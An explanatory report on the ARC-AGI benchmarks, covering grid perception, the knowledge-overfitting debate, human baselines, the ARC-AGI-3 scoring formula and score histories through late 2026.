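The o3 preview scored 82.8% on the same 400 evaluation tasks with six answers per task, and 91.5% with 1,024. Both scores were well above the average worker's but below 97.8%, the share of tasks that at least one of about ten people solved in two attempts. The workers' average reflects motivation as well as ability. They earned a flat $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, about a quarter of those given evaluation tasks did not finish, and 17% solved none. LeGris and colleagues warn that different pay or different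 participants might have changed the result.

### Whether early models could read the grids

Another explanation for the long plateau is that early models could often work out the rules but misread the grids. A language model usually receives a grid as one long line of digits, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it can be 60 tokens apart, counting separators.

*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, by Mikel Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas), sorts the tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 solved many of the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle that many suddenly solves most of the test. Steady improvement in handling larger grids could therefore look like a leap in reasoning.

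The human results suggest that larger grids don't contain harder rules. LeGris and colleagues found almost no correlation between output grid size and people's success on the evaluation tasks (−0.02), and only a weak one on the training tasks (−0.16).

Bober-Irizar also tested the idea by doubling every row and column, which makes a grid four times as large and leaves the rule almost unchanged. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged tasks, although it had solved all 39 at their normal size. Some of that drop is luck, because o1-mini doesn't always solve the same task twice. When Bober-Irizar retried 57 tasks that the model had solved in ARC Prize's tests, it solved 39. But it failed only about a third of the tasks in that retry, compared with about four fifths of the enlarged ones.

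Part of the difficulty may lie in writing out the answer, because every cell must be correct. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time will get a 100-cell grid entirely right about 90% of the time, but a 400-cell grid only 67% of the time.

Models did even worse with images. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o had to copy grids of up to ten by ten cells from images into text. It got the size right about half the time and never copied a whole grid correctly. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributes about 80% of vision-language models' failures on three similar puzzle collections to misperception. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that replacing text grids with images lowered scores on ARC itself. These studies explain why developers used text, but not models' low scores with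 text or the success of the o3 preview, which could not process images.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC measures only visual and spatial abstraction, where a five-year-old benefits from 500 million years of evolution. It adds that leaving out language to be fair to people may be unfair to language models. Bober-Irizar partly answers this by arguing that a truly general system should be able to handle grids.

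### A small network built for images

If reading the grid is a large part of the problem, a system designed for images should do well even without language. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 18 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model. The researchers trained it only on the 400 ARC training tasks and extra examples of those tasks. It solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks, and a combination of two such networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the average worker in LeGris and colleagues' study.

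The network places each grid at a random position and scale on a larger canvas and processes it in small square patches. This teaches it that a shape remains the same when it moves or grows. It also records each cell's row and column separately, so it can tell which cells are vertical neighbours. Together, these features build in some knowledge of two-dimensional space, and they raised the score from about 27% to 54.5%. Enlarging the network to 66 million parameters did not help, because the larger network fitted its limited training data too closely.

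But Hu and colleagues also used test-time training, in which their network trained for about 70 seconds on altered copies of each new task's examples before answering. With this training alone, it still solved 26.4% of tasks. Even with good perception, the network had to learn each new rule, so the paper's title overstates the result.

Greenblatt's results also limit how much poor perception can explain. With about 1,000 programs per task, better prompts and clearer text versions of the grids raised his score from 25% to 30%. He later gained 13 points by letting GPT-4o correct its programs, which did not change how well the model could see. But he also called its vision terrible and thought better vision would help a good deal. Poor perception probably made pretrained models look worse at reasoning than they were, and made o3's leap look more sudden, but it does not fully explain the low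 scores or the leap.

### The comparison that would settle the cause

A developer could separate the effects of scale and method by pretraining models of different sizes on the same data, excluding ARC tasks and imitations of them. The developer would then test three versions of each model on the same hidden tasks: one unchanged, one after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and one with test-time training. Each task would appear at normal and doubled size.

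Both approaches would have to use the same total computation. For example, a developer with 100 units could use them all to pretrain one large model, or use 50 to pretrain a smaller model and 50 to teach it to reason and let it answer at length. If the large model stayed near 10% as total computation grew while the reasoning model kept improving, the new method would have caused the jump. If both improved and the large model lagged, scale would be enough in principle but would take more computation. If the large model did well on small grids but failed on enlarged copies of them, poor perception would explain much of the plateau.

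No company has published such a comparison. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the closest public pair, but they cover only one model size, and R1's score is too low to show what produced o3's result.

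## ARC-AGI-2: whether high scores show adaptation or practice on similar tasks

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the o3 preview had already come close to the maximum score on the first version. Leading models initially scored only about 3% on the new tasks, but by November 2026 the best model scored 95.8%. ARC Prize believes that part of this rise comes from practice on very many similar tasks, which it calls knowledge overfitting. If so, the scores are weaker evidence that models can adapt to something new.

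### What the second version made harder

For the second version, Chollet and colleagues used larger grids with more objects and combined rules in four main ways:

- Several rules at once. In one task, the test-taker crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
- Rules in sequence. The test-taker places objects one after another, and each position depends on where the previous object ended up.
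- Rules that depend on context. The test-taker stacks shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of an outline.
- Symbols defined within the task. Coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

An invented task, much simpler than a real one, shows how a key works.

```
Pair 1       Pair 2       Test

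2 5 0        3 1 0        5 2 0
0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0
2 0 2        0 3 3        5 5 0

gives        gives        gives
5 0 5        0 1 1        ?
```

The first two cells of the top row are the key. The output is the bottom row with every cell of the first colour changed to the second. In the first pair, 2 becomes 5. The test grid reverses that key, so 5 becomes 2 and the answer is 2 2 0. Someone who had learned "2 becomes 5" from the first pair would know how that grid changes but not the rule of the task.

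The changes in ARC-AGI-2 sharply lowered the scores of both old and new methods. Icecuber's search program scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' test-time training system dropped from 56% to 2.5%, and the released version of o3 dropped from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise.

### How people did

To check that people could still solve the tasks, the designers paid 407 members of the public to try them between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers and received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62%. The typical attempt took 2.3 minutes.

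The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 follows from the designers' decision to drop any task that fewer than two people had solved. The average human score may understate what people can do, because anyone who looked at a task for more than five seconds and then moved on counted as having failed it.

Participants' results had no clear relationship with their occupations or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. This supports the designers' claim that the tasks don't depend on specialised knowledge.

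### From 3% to 95.8%

The scores below come from ARC Prize's own tests.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro with refinement software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
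| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

When ARC Prize (2025) published the two December results, it thought high accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, but that achieving it efficiently still required new ideas. Six months later, the best score was 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-2 still separates models that score similarly on ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. What it had learned about simple tasks carried over only partly to complex ones.

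### How practice could produce a high score

Ordinary overfitting means that a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. ARC Prize keeps its test tasks hidden to prevent this. Knowledge overfitting gets around the protection because the model practises on tasks that resemble the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it:

1. A developer asks a model to invent new tasks in the style of the public ones.
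2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model starts again at step 1, until it has practised on perhaps millions of tasks.

Suppose every task applies a sequence of operations chosen from a list of 100. There are a million possible three-step sequences, so a developer who systematically generated a million tasks could include them all. A hidden three-step task would then use a rule the model had already practised, though with different shapes and colours. A million tasks would cover only 1% of the 100 million four-step sequences, but a model that knew every three-step sequence might need to work out only one more step. Combining more rules, as ARC-AGI-2 does, therefore increases the number of tasks needed for this kind of practice but does not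 rule it out.

ARC Prize argues that dense practice brings the hidden tasks closer to ones the models have already practised, so the test requires less adaptation than its designers intended. It accepts that reasoning models can adapt, and this ability makes the practice useful on hidden tasks. It doesn't claim that the models merely memorise.

Chollet raised this objection before the first large jump in scores. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Patel asked whether a language model that scored 80% on ARC would show that such models were on track to AGI. Chollet replied that it would depend on how the model had done it. A model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would be relying on overlap between its training data and the test, and so "still using memorization". He therefore didn't invent the objection to explain away a result he disliked, but his reply also means that a high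 score alone could not have changed his mind.

There is good evidence that practice of this kind can help. The winner of the 2025 contest relied heavily on generated tasks and reached 24% with a small model. What the large companies did is less clear. When OpenAI presented the o3 preview in December 2024, its staff said they had not specifically targeted ARC and that the public ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of the model's training data. That statement concerned ARC-AGI-1 and an early model, so it doesn't show how later models reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

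### The colour code

ARC Prize's main evidence of overfitting comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. The model received each task as rows of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match ARC's code for those digits. The digits themselves don't suggest any colours, and a model picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

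The model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material. But ARC tasks have been public since 2019, and people have written about them and published programs that display them, so the model could have learned the code from ordinary web text. That the model knew the code doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of generated tasks, or that the knowledge raised its score. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it helped.

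An experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The researchers replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, but kept the rules the same. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

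| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On average, the model's score fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1, or roughly a fifth, and by about 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, or roughly a third. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had made the model overfit to the usual digits.

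That reading is plausible, but language models also see far more grids of digits than of punctuation in spreadsheets, code and mathematics, so some of the loss could come from a general unfamiliarity with the symbols. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model, which scored far below today's best. Still, GPT-5.2 can't have depended entirely on the familiar format, since it solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks without it.

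### Whether models find the intended rule

Researchers can also check how a model reached its answers by asking which rule it used. Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler ARC-style tasks with 480 test grids, each focused on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They gave three models the tasks as digits and asked for the output grid and the rule in words. They then judged by hand whether each rule matched the designers' intended rule, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

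With a moderate amount of reasoning and access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people got in an earlier study. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every worked example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. It also depended on the order of the digits, which are only labels.

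The comparison with people is imperfect. People saw coloured pictures, so digits could not mislead them, and about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. The models' rules also varied between runs. In a smaller repeat with 48 test grids, each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs only a little more than half the time.

When the models received pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so a score can understate a model's understanding as well as exaggerate it.

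A model that uses an unintended rule hasn't necessarily relied on practice, either. Gemini may have worked out its odd rule on the spot from the examples, which would be a kind of adaptation, even if it generalises badly. These results suggest that models and people look for different patterns more strongly than they suggest that models have seen the tasks before.

### Ten test grids for each rule

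A model that has found a rule should be able to apply it to any suitable grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They checked every task by hand, then tested eight reasoning models with public weights.

The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved all ten grids in only 23% of tasks, some but not all in 70%, and none in 7%.

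If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of tasks. It did so in 23%, which shows that it often had a rule that worked throughout. But even a model with the right rule would complete only about 35% of tasks if it had a 10% chance of an error on each grid. The mixed results probably include both partly correct rules and errors in applying correct ones.

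The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. Earlier exposure to the originals could explain some of that gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. For example, many of the new counting tasks show the count as stripes drawn over the input, while the originals usually used separate bars.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested how much practice alone can achieve. They trained the small image network designed by Hu and colleagues from scratch on the three worked examples of every task. It solved 18% of the test grids and completed 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples per task and the same test grids, it solved 77% of the grids and completed 58% of the tasks, beating every reasoning model in the study. This would not make it the most intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the reasoning models had only three examples of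 each rule.

The same study also has evidence that models form general ideas. The researchers recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a task's examples. They compared this state with its states after two other tasks, one that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, and one that used a different operation. The first state was closer to the one from the task with the same operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 72% when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike. The model apparently represents "move" or "recolour" similarly across quite different puzzles, though the researchers haven't shown that it uses these representations to find its answers. Practice on many puzzles could produce the same pattern, so the finding is evidence against rote memorisation but not against knowledge overfitting.

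### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could do more with a rule than fill in a grid. After seeing the worked examples of a task, a model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

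The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, mostly with little reasoning time. The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way, but succeeded at all five other uses on only 21% to 58% of them, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest tasks in the usual way but did about as well as Claude on all five other uses.

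Much of the drop comes simply from requiring five passes instead of one, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each use would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 tasks for which GPT-5.4 had earlier passed everything. Trying five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Different uses thus revealed only a few more weaknesses than repetition did.

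Beger and colleagues also found that models' answers were inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but made a mistake in another use of it, the mistaken answer matched the program only 21% of the time. They see this as a failure to apply a rule the model had correctly stated. But they asked each question in a fresh session, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. It may have found the rule in one session and missed it in another. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one full run and 188 in a second, but only 146 tasks were passed in both.

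To see how models handle unfamiliar tasks, the researchers also wrote 50 new ones by hand. On these, the five models passed all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. This fits the view that practice on public tasks had helped, especially since Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, a predecessor of GPT-5.4, had reportedly trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. However, the researchers judged the new tasks harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and they didn't measure how often people would pass all five uses.

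None of these studies tested the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which may find and apply rules more reliably than the models tested.

### Whether practice is a fair objection

People also get better at puzzles with practice. A chess player's skill is real even though it came from thousands of games, and the adults in ARC Prize's study had decades of experience with shapes and patterns. It may seem unfair to credit people with skills they gained from experience but discount a model's skills because they came from training.

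Chollet's definition answers part of this objection, because it counts experience against both people and models. The remaining difference is how much experience each has. Participants in ARC Prize's study made about 26 attempts per session, and the test was new to most of them. At 2.3 minutes per puzzle, a person would need about 13 years of eight-hour days to work through a million puzzles.

Whether it matters that a high score came from practice rather than adaptation depends on what the score is meant to show. Practice is enough if the goal is to do a familiar job, and it could also teach general habits, such as checking a guess against every example, that help with other problems. So people who expect scaling to succeed can describe the training loop as a working method for acquiring skills. But a developer can run the loop only on problems that are similar to ones it has thought of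 and that have answers a program can check. A high score obtained this way is therefore weak evidence that the system could handle a problem its developer didn't anticipate.

### How to tell the two apart

A developer could measure the effect of practice by training three copies of a model, one on no ARC-like tasks, one on a thousand and one on a million, and testing each on the hidden set. Suppose the copy trained on a million tasks scored 95%. If the copy trained on none scored 80%, adaptation or other training would account for most of the 95%, but if it scored only 20%, practice would account for most of it.

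The developer could also leave a whole family of tasks out of training, such as every task that contains a key, and then test the model on that family. A model that adapts well should score only slightly lower on that family than on the others, while one that relies on having trained on similar tasks should score much lower. Outsiders can't run either experiment on a commercial model, because they don't control its training data. They can recode the tasks, but they would also need to test people on the recoded versions to find out how much of the drop in score comes from the format.

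ARC Prize made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Knowledge overfitting could explain the gap, but the games also require exploration and planning over many moves, which ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles did not test. The gap also closed quickly. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra did far better on the games two months later.

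## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of games with no stated rules or goal. Players have to work these out by trying actions and seeing what happens, whereas a grid puzzle provides all the evidence at the start.

### How the games work

Each game fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell has one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, an undo key or a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

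In one public game, which ARC Prize calls cd82, one key turns a bucket and another applies paint. The player has to reproduce a picture in the top-left corner. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test, and cd82 requires all of them:

- Exploration. The player presses keys to find out what they do.
- Modelling. The player works out a rule that predicts results, such as that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes.
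- Goal-setting. Nobody mentions the picture in the corner, so the player has to guess that it is the target.
- Planning and execution. The player chooses a sequence of turns and dips, and changes it if something unexpected happens.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random moves sometimes win. In one public game, they would win it once in 355 tries. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones, and the designers wanted random play to beat them no more than once in 10,000 tries. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a player can restart the current level, but the restart counts as an action. The player can't replay finished levels or restart the whole game, so a system can't explore freely and then submit a perfect run.

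The 110 hidden games cover a wider range of rules than the 25 public ones, and the two sets overlap little. The designers also tried to make every game different from the others. They treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or hidden games are harder. The paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on hidden games, which is consistent with the paper. In the official setup of July 2026, it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on hidden ones, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

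### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline:

```
level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)^2

game score  = (1 × level 1 + 2 × level 2 + ... + n × level n)
              -----------------------------------------------
                            1 + 2 + ... + n

total score = average of all game scores
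```

An unfinished level scores 0. ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent finishes the first four.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
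| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | – | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%. ARC Prize limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so the agent could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, without finishing the last level.

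Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes. ARC Prize stops an agent once it uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best person, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that both rules changed on 14 April. In at least one level, the fewest actions a player could need had depended on a lucky early choice, so one person's luck could set the baseline for everyone. ARC Prize also raised the cap to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on most levels could make up for a poor score on another. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

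The paper is inconsistent about this cap. Its text and ARC Prize's current documentation limit the level score to 1.15, but its formula limits the ratio of human to agent actions to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32. An agent that uses far fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels and twice as many on the fifth would score 85% for the game under the text's rule and 96.5% under the formula.

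In either version, an agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first level but easily beats the baseline on the other four, its weighted average is at least 109%, which ARC Prize caps at 100%.

The squaring and the weights can also make steady progress look sudden. An agent that finishes only the first two of five levels, taking five times as many actions as the baseline on each, scores 0.8%. If it learns to finish all five with twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25%. If it then halves its actions, it scores 100%.

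### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It again paid them for each session, plus $5 for each game they solved. (ARC Prize's blog post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.) About ten people tried each game, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had finished every level the first time they saw it.

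As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on that rule. *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. Its complaint is that a game counts as solvable with only two successes in ten, and that the baseline then leaves out everyone who failed.

Typical people do much worse than 100%, according to ARC Prize's own data. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. These figures already exclude people who rushed through without trying and any attempt of 30 actions or fewer.

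OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A low human average makes OpenAI's models look better, but the estimate is plausible given how many people failed to finish. A model that scores about 50% may match an ordinary person, if the hidden games are about as hard for people as the public ones.

But the complaint does not explain the gap at launch. The best model scored 0.5%, about a hundredth of the score OpenAI estimated for the average tester. momom2 also objected that the score doesn't show how far a system is above human level, an objection that became relevant once models neared the maximum.

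### From 0.5% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results from two official setups, which differ in their harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Before September 2026, ARC Prize reported results only from the minimal setup, which the table lists as Standard.

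The scores below are for hidden games. They come from the paper and from ARC Prize's *Results* and its posts on individual models, including *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | Standard |
| March | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Standard |
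| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| June | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

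TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared, came from different setups. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The 62.7% is about twice the record Opus 5 had set in between.

Other companies soon caught up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% on 13 October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% on 9 November. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't include the setup for either, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's Standard score.

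Several models whose weights anyone can download are still far behind. In October, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, again with no setup stated. The DeepSeek model had scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so its skill at the grid puzzles carried over poorly to the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released a few weeks earlier, scored only about six points higher than the DeepSeek model on ARC-AGI-2 but reached 72.4% on the games.

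A team from Tufa Labs won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a system built specially for the test. It scored 12.6% on only three hidden games, using a small neural network to learn which actions were likely to change the screen and trying those first. Tufa Labs also won this year's contest, with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Its system is open source and runs offline, so it can't use a commercial model while it plays. The result suggests that high scores don't require the largest models. But because contest entrants design their systems for these games, it is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a general-purpose model.

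### Why earlier models failed

ARC Prize records every move in its tests, often with the model's written reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in May, examines 160 runs on the public games. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure.

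The most common failure was to work out what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had registered that another key applied paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to aim the bucket and copy the picture. Of the four abilities, it was good enough at exploring but failed at modelling and goal-setting.

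Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. They compared unfamiliar rules to those of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and scored 0%.

The third type of failure was to win a level without learning from it. The first level of the game ka59 was forgiving enough that Opus 4.7 finished it in 37 actions despite wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. Completing a level, especially an early one, therefore doesn't always show understanding, which is one reason to give later levels more weight.

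The two models scored almost equally badly but failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game based on mirror images, it mentioned the mirror effect but then listed Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as other possibilities.

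GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed it in a special mode that prompted it to describe its interpretation of what was happening. This prompting may have led GPT-5.5 to list more possibilities than it would have otherwise, which makes the comparison less reliable. ARC Prize also didn't report how many of the 160 runs showed each type of failure.

Later models overcame these problems in stages. In June, ARC Prize observed that Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects, while its predecessor had treated them as pictures, but that it still pursued wrong intermediate goals. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize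 credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which does little to explain why the model improved.

### What Astra did differently

Astra took this use of symbols further. ARC Prize found that it wrote unusually precise notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms in a fixed order. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the mechanisms' colours. In another, it wrote `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` to record the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

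Such notes help with two of the problems ARC Prize had found in May. To write them, the model has to state what it thinks each object does, and it can then carry that knowledge into the next level. The notes amount to a written world model, since Astra can use them to predict the result of a series of moves before making any. But they could be a by-product of good reasoning rather than its cause. One way to find out would be to stop Astra from using its shorthand and see whether its score fell.

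In the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now reports an almost all-or-nothing pattern among leading models. Once a model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

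This pattern makes it less likely that the scoring formula created the jump. ARC Prize's account suggests that models went from failing to understand most games to understanding most of them. If they had already been finishing nearly every level and had only learned to waste fewer moves, squaring would have exaggerated a modest improvement.

Astra's use of fewer actions than people doesn't necessarily mean that it learns from less evidence. People often press a key just to see what happens, because trying is easier than thinking it through. A model can reason for thousands of words before each move without lowering its score. The people who set the human baseline also had an incentive to finish games quickly but no particular reason to save moves.

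### What OpenAI has disclosed about the cause

OpenAI has published very little about how it made Astra. Its announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't describe them. OpenAI also said that Astra came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

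In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to say whether Astra was built on a newly pretrained model or to discuss its size or architecture. He did say that Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, and that much of the computation went into safety and alignment.

The amount of computation used to train the model depends on how long the chips ran as well as how many there were. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, how it divided the work between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or how much computation it used to train GPT-5.6. Outsiders therefore can't place the two models on a scaling curve and check whether Astra did better than its extra computation would predict.

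The "big bets" could be a larger version of an existing method or new ideas, whether minor or fundamental. If OpenAI combined the two, even its own researchers would need further experiments to separate their effects.

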